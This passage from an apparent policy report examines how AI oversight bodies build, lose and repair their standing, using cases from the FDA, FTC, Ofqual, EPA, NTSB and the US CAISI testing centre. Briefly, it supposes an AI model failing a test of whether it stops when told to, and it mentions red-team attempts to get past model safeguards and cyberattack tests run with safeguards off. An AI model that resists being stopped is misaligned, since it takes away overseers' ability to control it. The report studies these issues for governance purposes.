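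Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which now look legally vulnerable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history, which a new AI regulator would lack.

*AI has no future without credible regulation* (Mukunda, 2026) goes too far in arguing that the judgment makes it "functionally impossible" to build a non-partisan expert agency. The FDA's commissioner has never had protection from dismissal, and the postmaster general sat in the president's cabinet in the period Carpenter studied, yet both agencies gained much of their independence through reputation. Their example suggests that reputation will now matter more to American regulators, though it may protect an agency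 better than its leader. Gifford Pinchot, the head of the Forest Service, was one of the most admired officials of the period, but President Taft fired him in 1910. The dismissal helped split Taft's party before the next election.

Congress can still make interference harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. These rules could backfire if a president fired the minority's members, as Trump did at the FTC, because the agency might then be unable to act.

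The judgment may affect testing institutes less than regulators. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it cited an earlier case that treated powers of "an investigative and informative nature" differently. A federal centre that tested models but could not give orders might therefore qualify for protection.

The position of its staff is also uncertain. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted in the ABA Journal, thinks the judgment's broad language could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees. Mukunda points to a separate policy, now being challenged in court, that lets the administration strip about 50,000 civil servants of protections against dismissal. An evaluator who could be fired for an unwelcome finding may soften it without being asked.

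### Who directs the US testing centre

The US government's AI testing centre already has a problem with control from above. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently become the centre's informal superior (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The centre had no permanent head, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next had resigned after a few months.

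Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It needs the money, as its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. But if the centre cleared a company that the president favoured, or criticized Anthropic during its dispute with the administration, outsiders would have good reason to wonder whether the centre or the White House had made the decision.

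Carpenter's conditions explain this better than *Trump v. Slaughter*, which came two months after the first director's dismissal and so did not cause it. Most Americans have probably never heard of the centre, which has stopped publishing its reports, so they would not notice losing it. Its supporters include OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing, and some members of Congress, who have asked why the reports stopped. So far neither has made it damaging for the White House to interfere.

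### Reputation and reorganization

Politicians can also weaken an agency by reorganizing it. In the Flemish study of newspaper coverage, Boon and colleagues measured an agency's reputation by the share of articles that praised or blamed it over the previous three years. Good press did not protect agencies from reorganization. Bad press raised the risk only up to a point, and the estimated chance of a reorganization had fallen back to roughly zero once about 20% of the coverage was negative.

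They suggest that politicians may get used to criticism of some agencies, or may keep an unpopular agency because it takes the blame for them. An AI regulator with a terrible reputation might therefore survive for years even if nobody trusted its rulings.

These results warrant caution. A scandal could cause both bad press and a reorganization, and one of the main analyses covered only 12 agencies. The researchers also counted many kinds of change as reorganization, including moving an agency under a new superior, changing its legal form and giving it new tasks. Ministers might give new tasks to an agency they admire and merge one they don't. If so, good press would make some changes more likely and others less likely, and the effects could cancel out.

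The study also tests Carpenter's theory only partly, because an agency can get favourable coverage without having supporters who would punish a minister for interfering.

### The objection that reputation weakens democracy

An oversight body may want deference from politicians, but Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) argue in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* that this deference can be bad for everyone else. Their objection has three steps.

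First, a good reputation discourages politicians from investigating an agency. They tend to investigate when voters or interest groups complain, and they gain little by attacking an agency that people admire. Bertelli and Busuioc cite Susan Moffitt's research on the FDA's public advisory committees. The committees reviewed the riskiest drugs, which were more likely to have safety problems later, but the FDA was less likely to face a congressional hearing when it had consulted them.

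Second, reputation can let an agency override limits that a legislature set in advance. Legislators write an agency's duties and procedures to preserve the bargain behind the law, but an agency with enough support of its own can reopen that bargain. In 1905, for example, Pinchot persuaded Congress to transfer the national forests to his bureau, then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that were not in the law. His opponents in Congress were furious but could do little.

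Third, an agency's reputation may rest on expertise it doesn't have. Before the 2008 financial crisis, governments, banks and foreign regulators admired Britain's Financial Services Authority for its light-touch approach. But the agency badly underestimated the risks banks were taking and failed to notice that Northern Rock could easily run out of money. The government later abolished it. The first step makes this kind of mistake more dangerous, because politicians have little reason to check an agency that is widely praised.

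Bertelli and Busuioc add that an agency's supporters may not represent the public. They consider this less of a problem when the supporters are representative and when the agency is as competent as people think. An AI institute's most attentive supporters are likely to be developers and safety researchers, who are a tiny and unusual part of the population.

The main reply is that reputation helps agencies reach sound decisions, because it lets experts resist politicians who want a convenient answer. Bertelli and Busuioc accept that this happens. Carpenter also found that agencies with strong reputations before 1928 were more capable than others. *Strengthening State Capacity*, a study of more than 2,700 American cities between 1875 and 1905, gives some indirect support. After a civil service reform reached a city's post office, delivery errors and costs fell and workers stayed longer in their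 jobs, a pattern consistent with less political interference. But the law protected these workers, so the study shows the value of insulation from politics rather than of reputation.

The reply is strongest where mistakes come to light quickly. If a post office loses letters, its customers complain within days and its reputation suffers. But a bank regulator can be wrong for years before a crisis exposes it, and so can an AI oversight body that guards against rare disasters. The reply is also weaker for choices about values, such as whether to impose the age check on a companion chatbot, because expertise gives officials no special right to make them.

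The objection is worth addressing now, even though most AI oversight bodies have too little standing to intimidate a minister, because checks will be easier to introduce before a body has gained powerful allies.

One check is to review the body on a fixed schedule, so that no politician has to take the blame for starting an investigation. The reviewers also need a reason to be thorough. *The Reputational Basis of Public Accountability* (Busuioc and Lodge, 2015) argues that overseers manage their own reputations when they hold others to account. A national audit office, which builds its reputation by finding faults, would therefore be a better choice than a panel of the body's supporters. The office could also commission the exercise with secretly dangerous models, to check that the evaluators deserve their reputation.

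A legislature could also require any new power that a body claims for itself to lapse after a year unless legislators vote to keep it. This rule would have forced a vote on Pinchot's fees. Making all of a regulator's powers expire regularly would be a bad idea, because companies would use each renewal to bargain for weaker rules.

A third check would separate technical findings from final decisions. Evaluators would report whether a model was dangerous. A minister or agency head could overrule their recommendation by signing a written explanation, but could not rewrite the finding. Elected politicians would still make the final decision, and voters would know whom to blame, as Roberts wants. Congress could probably still require this, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A superior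 who can fire the evaluators could still pressure them before they write the finding, so this check also depends on how far American courts let Congress protect evaluators' jobs.

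## Losing standing after a contested decision, and regaining it

A contested decision is a ruling or formal proposal that an important audience publicly refuses to accept. Oversight bodies can't avoid such decisions, since a body that never angered anyone would probably not be stopping much. But some of them cost a body influence for years. This can happen in three ways:

- The decision proves wrong, as the FDA's approval of Vioxx did.
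- Somebody reverses it, or the body abandons it under pressure. Companies then have more reason to fight the next ruling, even if this one was right.
- It turns an audience into an organized enemy, which goes on to attack the body's other work.

Better evidence makes a body less likely to be wrong, but it does much less to stop a nervous minister or a lobbying campaign.

### The FTC and children's television

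In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to ban all television advertising in programmes watched by many children too young to understand what an advertisement is. For older children, it proposed to ban advertisements for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth and to make companies selling other sugary foods pay for health messages.

The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, expected few politicians to side with sellers of junk food against children. But before the formal notice appeared, The Washington Post wrote that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny". Pertschuk recalls in *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981) that the ridicule hurt more because it came from a liberal newspaper. The ridicule also deprived the FTC of its best argument, that it was defending families.

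Cereal, sugar, sweet and toy companies fought the proposal, along with broadcasters and farmers. Tobacco companies joined them because they expected to be regulated next. *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Westen, 2006) reports that the opponents raised $16 million, equal to a quarter of the FTC's budget. Westen, who ran the proceeding, regrets putting so many remedies into one proposal, because it gave each industry a reason to join the others.

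In spring 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency briefly shut down. The *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980*, passed that May, barred the FTC from using "unfairness" as the basis for the children's advertising rule. It also stopped the agency from starting any new rule against unfair advertising until autumn 1982. Other restrictions, unrelated to children, kept the FTC from writing rules about industry standards and certification, and from studying insurance companies unless a congressional committee asked it to. Congress did not reauthorize the agency for more than a decade, according to Beales's *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (2004).

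The FTC's moral reputation failed first, among journalists and members of Congress who came to think it was usurping the role of parents. Its procedural reputation also suffered when a judge disqualified Pertschuk for bias after he gave a frank speech about children's advertising. An appeals court reversed the disqualification, but Pertschuk still stepped aside.

The proposal was technically weak too. By 1981 the FTC's staff had confirmed the agency's central claim, that children of six and under don't understand that advertisements are trying to persuade them. But the staff couldn't write a workable rule, because young children watch the same programmes as everyone else. Very young children made up half the audience of only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. To cover Saturday-morning television, the FTC would have had to ban advertising wherever very young children made up only about 19%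 of the audience. The staff also struggled to define the harmful foods, since dried fruit and potato chips turned out to be among the worst for teeth. They could have discovered much of this by trying to draft the rule before announcing it.

An audience can also turn hostile without lobbyists. Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, appealed against a tribunal's decision because it wanted a paediatrician removed from the medical register. *Leaving Hospital* (Moore, 2020) reports that the appeal caused outrage and that an independent review found it had severely damaged doctors' trust in the council. Doctors who fear a regulator may hide mistakes that others could learn from. An AI oversight body that relies on engineers to report incidents could lose those reports if it made an example of one engineer for an honest error.

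### Ofqual's grading algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had advised holding them with students spaced apart. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, instead told Ofqual to standardize teachers' predicted grades so that results would not be much higher than in 2019. Schools sent in a predicted grade and a ranking for each student, and Ofqual's algorithm combined these with data on past results, including the school's own.

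Ofqual (2020) reports that 89% of those who answered its consultation agreed with the aims of the adjustment. But the algorithm then lowered 39.1% of the grades that teachers had predicted for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. According to Research Professional News (2020), it lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, and raised just over 2%.

Events then moved quickly, as Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the House of Commons Education Committee in September 2020:

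- On 11 August Scotland abandoned its own adjustment. Williamson decided that English students could appeal using their marks in mock exams, although Ofqual advised that it might not be able to do this and still award valid grades.
- On 13 August students received their A-level results.
- At about 3 p.m. on 15 August, Ofqual published rules for the new appeals, which it had agreed with Williamson's department. Williamson telephoned that evening to object. The board met at about 10 p.m., and Ofqual withdrew the rules.
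- On 16 August the board decided to give students the grades their teachers had predicted. The government announced the change the next day.

Taylor used an example to explain why people rejected the results. In it, 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them do badly on the day and get a B. To keep results at the usual level, Ofqual had to give Bs to about 200 students who had never sat the exam and who reasonably thought they were A students. Even if the total number of Bs was right, each of those students could see their own B as arbitrary.

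The failure was therefore mainly procedural, and it damaged Ofqual's reputation with students and parents. Ofqual had checked that the gap between richer and poorer students did not widen, but students had no chance to affect their results before those results put university places at risk. Ofqual's moral reputation suffered as well. The algorithm couldn't adjust grades in very small classes, so students in those classes kept their teachers' more generous grades, which particularly helped private schools. Ofqual knew this beforehand and had found no solution, though it says the adjustment still reduced private schools' overall advantage.

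Taylor also argued that a better algorithm would not have saved the policy. This view suited him as Ofqual's chair, but the other three parts of the United Kingdom used different models and had to abandon them too. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation found that the four exam regulators had not fully explained the limits of their models and had shown their methods to too few outside experts. They had also checked few individual results before publication, although complaints about students whose grades fell far below their teachers' predictions were easy to foresee.

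Ofqual lost its ability to correct generous grading by teachers. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, Williamson promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", and teachers set that year's grades with no statistical adjustment. The Royal Statistical Society (2021) feared that this plan would put quality control at risk. Ofqual still had a legal duty to maintain standards from year to year, but it could not use statistical adjustment, its main tool for doing so.

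The reversal also made it hard to tell who was in charge. The parliamentary committee's chair complained that no single authority seemed to be making the final decision. OpenAI's board created similar confusion when it dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023 and took him back within days.

### Aducanumab

After the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, other institutions stopped deferring to the agency's judgment, although it never reversed the approval. The drug removes amyloid plaques, protein deposits that build up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. It later announced that, with more data, one trial showed a 22% slower decline in patients on the high dose, though the other showed no benefit.

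In November 2020, ten of the 11 voting members of an FDA advisory committee opposed the drug and the other abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*. The FDA still gave it accelerated approval the following June, because it judged that clearing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients. It had never asked the committee about approval on that basis, because a senior official had indicated that the agency was not considering it.

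Three committee members resigned after the FDA approved aducanumab. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (2024), by Heidebrink and Paulson, reports that health systems including the Cleveland Clinic, Mount Sinai, Mass General Brigham and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer the drug, citing doubts about its safety and effectiveness. It also describes a congressional report that followed an 18-month investigation and called the approval process "rife with irregularities". The congressional report criticized the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen, failing to record some of their contacts and dismissing its own statisticians' unfavourable review.

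Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, usually pays for drugs the FDA has approved. In April 2022 CMS (2022), the agency that runs Medicare, limited coverage of every drug of this type. If the FDA had approved a drug only because it cleared plaques, Medicare would pay for it only in randomized trials. If a drug had directly shown a benefit to patients, Medicare would also pay for it in other approved studies. CMS had never before proposed to cover a drug only if patients joined a randomized trial, according to *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services* (Greenberg, Fernandez Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

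Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit. European and Japanese regulators had also refused to approve it, but they make their own decisions, so their refusals are weaker evidence of lost deference than the refusals by American hospitals and Medicare.

Medicare also had a financial reason to scrutinize the drug. Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year, and by one estimate, it could double the $37 billion a year that Medicare spent on drugs given mainly in clinics. But Medicare imposed the limits even after Biogen had halved the price, and the hospitals' stated objections were medical.

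Nobody has proved that the FDA was wrong about the drug. Two later drugs that clear the same plaques slowed the disease a little, so its reasoning was not absurd. But the agency had damaged its procedural reputation with its advisers, its technical reputation with hospitals and its moral reputation with Congress. It also lost some of its ability to get new treatments to patients. When it gave one of the later drugs full approval in July 2023, Medicare still required doctors to take part in a registry that tracks how their patients fare, the American Hospital Association reported.

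### Repair at the EPA and the FTC

In early 1983 many members of Congress suspected that the leaders of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were doing favours for polluters and using its toxic waste clean-up programme for political advantage. The House of Representatives had held the agency's head, Anne Burford, in contempt for withholding documents. Burford resigned in March, and a jury later convicted the clean-up programme's former head of lying to Congress.

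President Reagan brought back William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first head. Ruckelshaus was famous for leaving the Justice Department in 1973 rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. In his first days back, he told staff that the agency would work "in a fishbowl". Senior officials would publish their appointment calendars. Staff had to add any important new facts or arguments they received from outsiders about a proposed rule to the docket, the public file of evidence for that rule.

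The agency did recover in some ways. By 1985 it had replaced most of the roughly 1,800 employees it lost between 1981 and 1983. That year it cut the lead allowed in petrol by about 90%, under a rule it had proposed while Ruckelshaus was in charge. Later heads of the EPA issued their own versions of the fishbowl memo.

Openness may deserve only part of the credit. The Senate confirmed Ruckelshaus by 97 votes to 0 before he issued the memo, so senators already trusted him. Most of Burford's senior officials had also left. Congress was still unwilling to rely on the agency's discretion eighteen months after Ruckelshaus returned. In November 1984 it passed a hazardous waste law with many deadlines, some of which would trigger automatic bans on dumping waste in the ground if the EPA missed them.

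The FTC's experience also suggests that openness has limits. The 1980 law required the agency to list its meetings with outsiders about proposed rules in its weekly calendar and to keep public records of them, yet it took much longer than the EPA to recover. The EPA's critics suspected secret favours, so publishing its contacts addressed their complaint directly, but disclosing meetings could not reassure FTC critics who thought the agency was interfering in family life.

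Pertschuk had some success with a more personal approach. In 1979 Joseph Early, a congressman from Worcester, Massachusetts, asked what the FTC had ever done for the city's people and walked out of a hearing. Pertschuk's staff searched the local newspaper and found 15 advertisements that showed benefits of the agency's work, such as discounts on Levi's jeans. Pertschuk wrote to Early about them, and the agency's Boston office held a conference for small businesses in Worcester. A year later Early publicly praised the FTC. The effort did not prevent the 1980 law, and Pertschuk admits he waited nearly a year before first visiting Early.

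The FTC's relations with Congress eventually improved a great deal. Its 2003 Do Not Call Rule, which lets people refuse telemarketing calls, won an "enthusiastic endorsement" from Congress, according to the law firm Collier Shannon Scott. Almost any voter could see the point of the rule, but it came 25 years after the children's proposal.

### Are agencies' own mistakes to blame?

Asterisk's reviewer attributes the FDA's decline to "a society-wide collapse in institutional trust" rather than to the agency's own conduct. The review contrasts this view with a New York Times article that blamed years of self-inflicted damage. If the reviewer is right, an AI oversight body could prepare its first ruling perfectly and still lose the public's trust.

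Surveys could help to tell the explanations apart if they asked about several agencies and recorded which party people support.

| Explanation | Trust in the agency, by party | Trust in other agencies |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's own mistake | Falls in both parties soon after the mistake | Changes little |
| Polarization | Falls in one party, and holds or rises in the other | Splits in the same way at agencies caught up in the same dispute |
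| General distrust | Falls in both parties, usually over years | Falls at most agencies, including those with no scandal |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of each party's supporters trust an AI regulator before a contested ruling. Afterwards, trust falls to 50% in one party and 30% in the other. Meanwhile, trust in a food regulator with no scandal falls from 60% to 58% in the first party and to 45% in the second. Subtracting the food regulator's losses suggests that the ruling reduced trust in the AI regulator by 8 points in the first party and 15 in the second. This assumes that, without the ruling, trust in both regulators would have fallen equally within each party.

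The FDA's poll ratings fell between 2000 and 2006, but the published figures are not broken down by party, so they can't show whether mistakes or polarization caused the fall. Polls about another US health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, fit polarization better. The Pew Research Center found that large majorities in both parties viewed the agency favourably in spring 2020. A few years later, most Democrats still did, but only a minority of Republicans. This doesn't rule out mistakes as a cause, because the two parties' supporters may have judged the same mistakes differently.

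Ofqual's case fits the first explanation better. A survey in late 2020 asked the same people about exams in general and about that year's grades. Booth's *Trust in GCSEs plummets after exams fiasco, Ofqual survey reveals* reports that 27% agreed that people trusted that year's GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, compared with 75% for a normal year. Ofqual's *Perceptions of A levels, GCSEs and other qualifications* shows that general confidence in the exams rose. General distrust can't explain why the same people gave such different answers in one survey. But the survey asked about qualifications, not about Ofqual, and students had by then received their teachers' grades, so some people may have distrusted those grades instead of the algorithm.

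The aducanumab case supports the same conclusion. Hospitals that refused the drug kept prescribing others the FDA had approved, which they would probably not have done if they had lost faith in government agencies generally.

The FTC's proposal on children's advertising probably made the agency an easier target in a fight over regulation that it would have faced anyway. Beales, who ran its consumer protection bureau in 2004, blames the proposal's overreach. But inflation and a weak economy had already turned many politicians against regulation, and Congress was also attacking the FTC's plans for funeral homes and used-car dealers. Pertschuk thinks that by late 1979 no amount of courting Congress could have held back the anti-regulatory "tidal wave".

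Polarization and general distrust therefore seem to explain much of what happens in opinion polls. They explain much less of why hospitals, insurers or ministers stop relying on a body's judgment about a particular matter, and whether a ruling sticks depends more directly on them than on the polls. A hostile climate also makes mistakes more damaging, so distrust is a reason for an AI body to prepare more carefully.

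### Preparing for the first contested ruling

The EU AI Office may have little time to prepare, since the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks. Any AI oversight body should choose a first case it can prove. The FTC's experience suggests the body should also draft the order before opening the case. For example, a regulator that wants to restrict models capable of finding unknown software flaws could check its draft against every major model on sale. If the draft would also ban the tools hospitals use to find flaws in their own systems, the regulator would learn this in private and could rewrite it.

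The oversight body should also avoid combining too many demands. A single proposal covering hacking, training data and freely downloadable models would unite large developers, start-ups and university researchers in opposition. Separate cases take longer, and companies can fight each one, but most companies will have little reason to spend money on a case that doesn't affect them.

Before it rules, the body should publish what evidence would lead it to reverse its decision. It might promise to lift a restriction if an independent team fails to get past the model's safeguards in 300 separate attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With only 100 attempts, it would be about 37%, so the shorter test would often clear a model with that weakness. This assumes the attempts are independent, so the team should use many different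 methods.

A published standard also makes it harder for the body to change its reasons late in the case, as the FDA did with aducanumab. If new evidence justifies a different reason, the body should take that reason back to its advisers before ruling.

The body should appoint independent reviewers before anyone knows the result, so that it can't pick people who already agree with it. The reviewers should include someone the developers respect and someone the developers' critics respect. The body should promise to publish their report whatever they conclude, though it can keep dangerous technical details confidential. If the reviewers reject the ruling, the body should either change it or answer them point by point, because asking for advice and then appearing to ignore it may be worse than not asking.

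Ofqual's mistake suggests that a regulator should check how a ruling would affect particular people before issuing it. An AI regulator could pick 20 organizations that depend on a model, including a hospital, a school and a small software company, and ask each what it would do the day after the model was withdrawn. If the hospital needed a month to switch to another model, the regulator could allow for that in the ruling.

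The body should also start recording its outside contacts before the case begins. The AI Office, which relies on private technical dialogue with providers, could publish the date, participants and subject of each meeting without revealing technical secrets. Companies may then speak less freely, but a complete record would help the Office answer the kind of suspicion the FDA faced over Biogen. Before the case, the Office could also meet legislators who are likely to hear complaints, so that lobbyists aren't the first to describe the Office to them.

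Finally, the regulator needs a written plan for correcting errors that says who can change a ruling, how quickly they must decide and who will announce the change. The regulator and its minister should agree in advance which decisions belong to each of them. Ofqual and Williamson were still arguing about this two days after students received their results. The plan should also allow partial corrections. If the evidence against one of five restricted models turns out to be wrong, the regulator could lift the restriction on that model within days, explain the mistake and keep the other four restricted.

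There is little direct evidence that people forgive a body more readily when it corrects itself in this way. But a body that follows a plan it published months earlier can show that it is not simply giving in to pressure, and it has a better chance of keeping the parts of the ruling that were right.

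## Control of the public account

A plan for correcting errors has to include who will announce the correction, because most people judge a ruling by what they hear about it, without reading the case file. Control of the public account is influence over which facts about a decision become known, when, and from whom. No oversight body has complete control, because developers, legislators, leakers and journalists each know part of the story and have their own reasons for telling it.

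Suppose a testing institute runs ten tests on an AI model. The model passes nine and fails the one that checks whether it stops when told to. The institute could handle this in four ways:

- Explanation: it publishes all ten results and says how serious it thinks the failure is, and why.
- Selective emphasis: it announces that the model passed nine tests and puts the failure in an annex.
- Secrecy: it confirms only that it tested the model.
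- Deception: it announces that it found nothing wrong.

Selective emphasis is the hardest of these to judge, because every sentence can be true and any summary leaves something out. An omission is misleading if knowing the missing fact would change readers' conclusions. A hospital that wants a model to run equipment would certainly care whether the model stops when told to, so hiding that result in an annex comes close to deception.

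Emphasis can also mislead across a series of reports, even if none of them contains a false statement. If the institute found serious flaws in four of ten American models and four of ten Chinese ones but published only the Chinese results, many readers would conclude that American models were safer.

### How two stories reached Congress

According to Asterisk, Carpenter gives more of the credit for the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 to the FDA and its allies in Congress than to the disasters that people often say produced them. In this account, the agency and its allies shaped what the public heard about those disasters.

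The FDA had wanted the power to approve medicines for years before the sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937, and a reform bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The deaths received little news coverage at first. Asterisk's reviewer says most of the victims were African-American men, whom the press largely ignored. The Department of Agriculture, then the FDA's parent agency, later helped write a report that drew attention to the death of a young white girl. Public sympathy followed, and Congress passed the law.

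The department had a good legal argument as well. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no grounds to act.

This account was selective about which victims it described, but the girl had taken the same poison as everyone else, and the gap in the law was real. Still, focusing on a victim whom prejudiced readers would pity also accommodated their view that the other deaths mattered less.

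In 1962, a drug bill that the FDA had helped draft was failing, despite hearings led by Senator Estes Kefauver. Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee leaked word to Morton Mintz of The Washington Post that Frances Kelsey had refused to approve thalidomide, and Mintz confirmed the story with the FDA. In July he published an article calling her a heroine. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and the bill became law in October. Carpenter calls the article the result of "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation".

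The story was true, but it supported only part of the bill. Kelsey had used the FDA's existing power over safety to block thalidomide, and nobody was complaining that the drug failed to work as a sedative. The story was a weak argument for making companies prove that medicines are effective, but a much better one for controls on clinical research, because the manufacturer had already given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients. Congress passed both measures. Experts had testified in favour of reform, but their evidence alone had not been enough to advance the bill.

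An AI oversight body would find it harder to manage a story this well. Asterisk's reviewer thinks the FDA now has less control over what its audiences hear, partly because people can more easily see its mistakes and find dissenting views. A developer that dislikes a regulator's account of events can publish its own to millions of people within an hour.

### When agencies answer their critics

Two studies of Israel's banking regulator examined when an agency responds publicly. In *Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence* (2013), Moshe Maor, Sharon Gilad and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom looked at which publicly expressed opinions about its work the regulator answered and which it ignored. Their second study, *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication* (2015), compared its replies to different accusations from 1996 to 2012. The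 table gives the main patterns, as Maor summarizes them in *Taking Stock*.

| Subject of the opinion or accusation | The regulator's usual response |
|---|---|
| An area where it had a strong reputation | Silence |
| A matter outside its own jurisdiction | Silence |
| A core area where its reputation was weaker, or an area where it was still forming | A reply |
| Regulation that was too lenient | Admitting a problem but mostly blaming others |
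| Regulation that was too strict | Denial |

Replying to an accusation draws attention to it and suggests that the agency takes it seriously. If people already think well of the agency's work in the area the accusation concerns, few will believe it, so the agency has little to gain by replying. If its reputation in that area is weak, people have no particular reason to doubt the critic and may take silence as an admission.

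Blame probably explains the difference between the two accusations. When a regulator has been too lenient, the harm is often visible, but the regulator can blame the banks that caused it. It has nobody else to blame for rules that are too strict, because it wrote or enforced them itself.

Maor cites a similar pattern at the US Federal Reserve. Manuela Moschella and Luca Pinto found that when the Fed was more worried about having its policies reversed, it talked more about subjects on which its reputation was weak or new, such as financial regulation, and less about inflation, where its reputation was established.

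These studies examine what agencies said and don't show whether anyone believed them. The regulator's weak areas may also have attracted more serious accusations, which any agency would have answered. Jan Boon and colleagues object that the way news organizations work may interfere with an agency's signals. Maor replies that agencies still vary their messages according to the strength of their reputation, regardless of how the press treats those messages.

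Campaigners will probably accuse the EU AI Office of being too slow with OpenAI, while companies accuse it of stifling European start-ups. If it behaves like the Israeli regulator, it will blame the slowness on a lack of staff and deny that it is stifling anyone. It would be more convincing if it answered both groups with the same figures, such as how many cases it has open, how long each has taken and how many involve small companies.

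### The NTSB's bargain with companies

The NTSB controls the public account of an accident partly by inviting the manufacturer, the airline and others with relevant expertise to become parties to the investigation. Their engineers work alongside the Board's staff and see the evidence as it comes in. In return, each party agrees not to release information from the investigation without the Board's approval. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party, and the Board alone determines the probable cause of the accident.

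The Board keeps the public informed in the meantime. It briefs reporters in the first days, keeping to facts and avoiding theories about the cause, and usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month. Later it opens a public file of evidence. The parties can argue their case there in writing, and readers can compare their arguments with the evidence.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. That June, while the NTSB was still investigating, Boeing, a party to the investigation, held a briefing at its factory. It gave reporters unpublished information about the investigation and its own opinions about possible causes. Two days later, the NTSB announced that Boeing had "blatantly violated" its rules, and Boeing apologized. The company remained a party but lost access to information from the investigation. It also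 lost the right to question other participants at a hearing in August, where the Board would subpoena it to appear.

The sanction could not undo the disclosure to reporters, but it embarrassed Boeing and deprived the company of early information about a fault in its own aircraft, which other manufacturers will have noticed. The NTSB had gone further in 2018, when it removed Tesla from a fatal crash investigation for releasing information too soon, though Tesla said it had already decided to leave.

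The bargain has disadvantages. Excluding a manufacturer can deprive investigators of expertise they need, and the rules let companies learn things months before the victims' families do.

An AI oversight body could offer developers similar terms after an incident, but the threat of exclusion would be weaker. The NTSB holds the wreckage and the flight recorders, whereas an AI developer usually holds the logs and the model. A developer that lost access to the investigation could run its own and publish the result. The body would therefore need a legal right to the evidence and would have to publish the basic facts quickly enough that journalists didn't depend on the developer for them.

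### CAISI's halt to public reports

CAISI, the American AI testing centre, has lost much of its control over the public account of its work. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The instruction came amid worries that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies.

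The month before, the Commerce Department had deleted its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also recounts. This left supporters and critics with little other information about the deletion, and The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* predicted that both would see it as evidence of disagreement inside the government.

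The centre still publishes some of its research, although ABC News reported in November that it had stopped. The news list of its parent institute, NIST, shows draft guidance on testing and three assessments of Chinese models since June. CAISI (2026), for example, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model when it was released. The list shows no new assessment devoted to an American model, although NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes evaluating "U.S. and adversary" systems in the centre's mission.

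In July the British and American centres published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in which American models appear anonymously. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In another test, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in across 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average.

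Companies can learn from this report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but not which American products are much better at attacking when their safeguards are switched off, as they were in the tests. Leaving out the names also protects little, because the British institute had already identified Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as able to complete a simulated attack of this kind.

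Before the halt, officials had used CAISI's work to promote American companies. When CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones, NIST published the results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". The finding may well have been right, but if a government testing centre publishes detailed criticism only of foreign competitors, people abroad will treat even its accurate reports as advertising.

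Members of both parties have complained. Republican Senator Ted Budd argued in a letter that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick to justify blocking the reports. He also complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models did not cover propaganda and censorship, which CAISI was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan.

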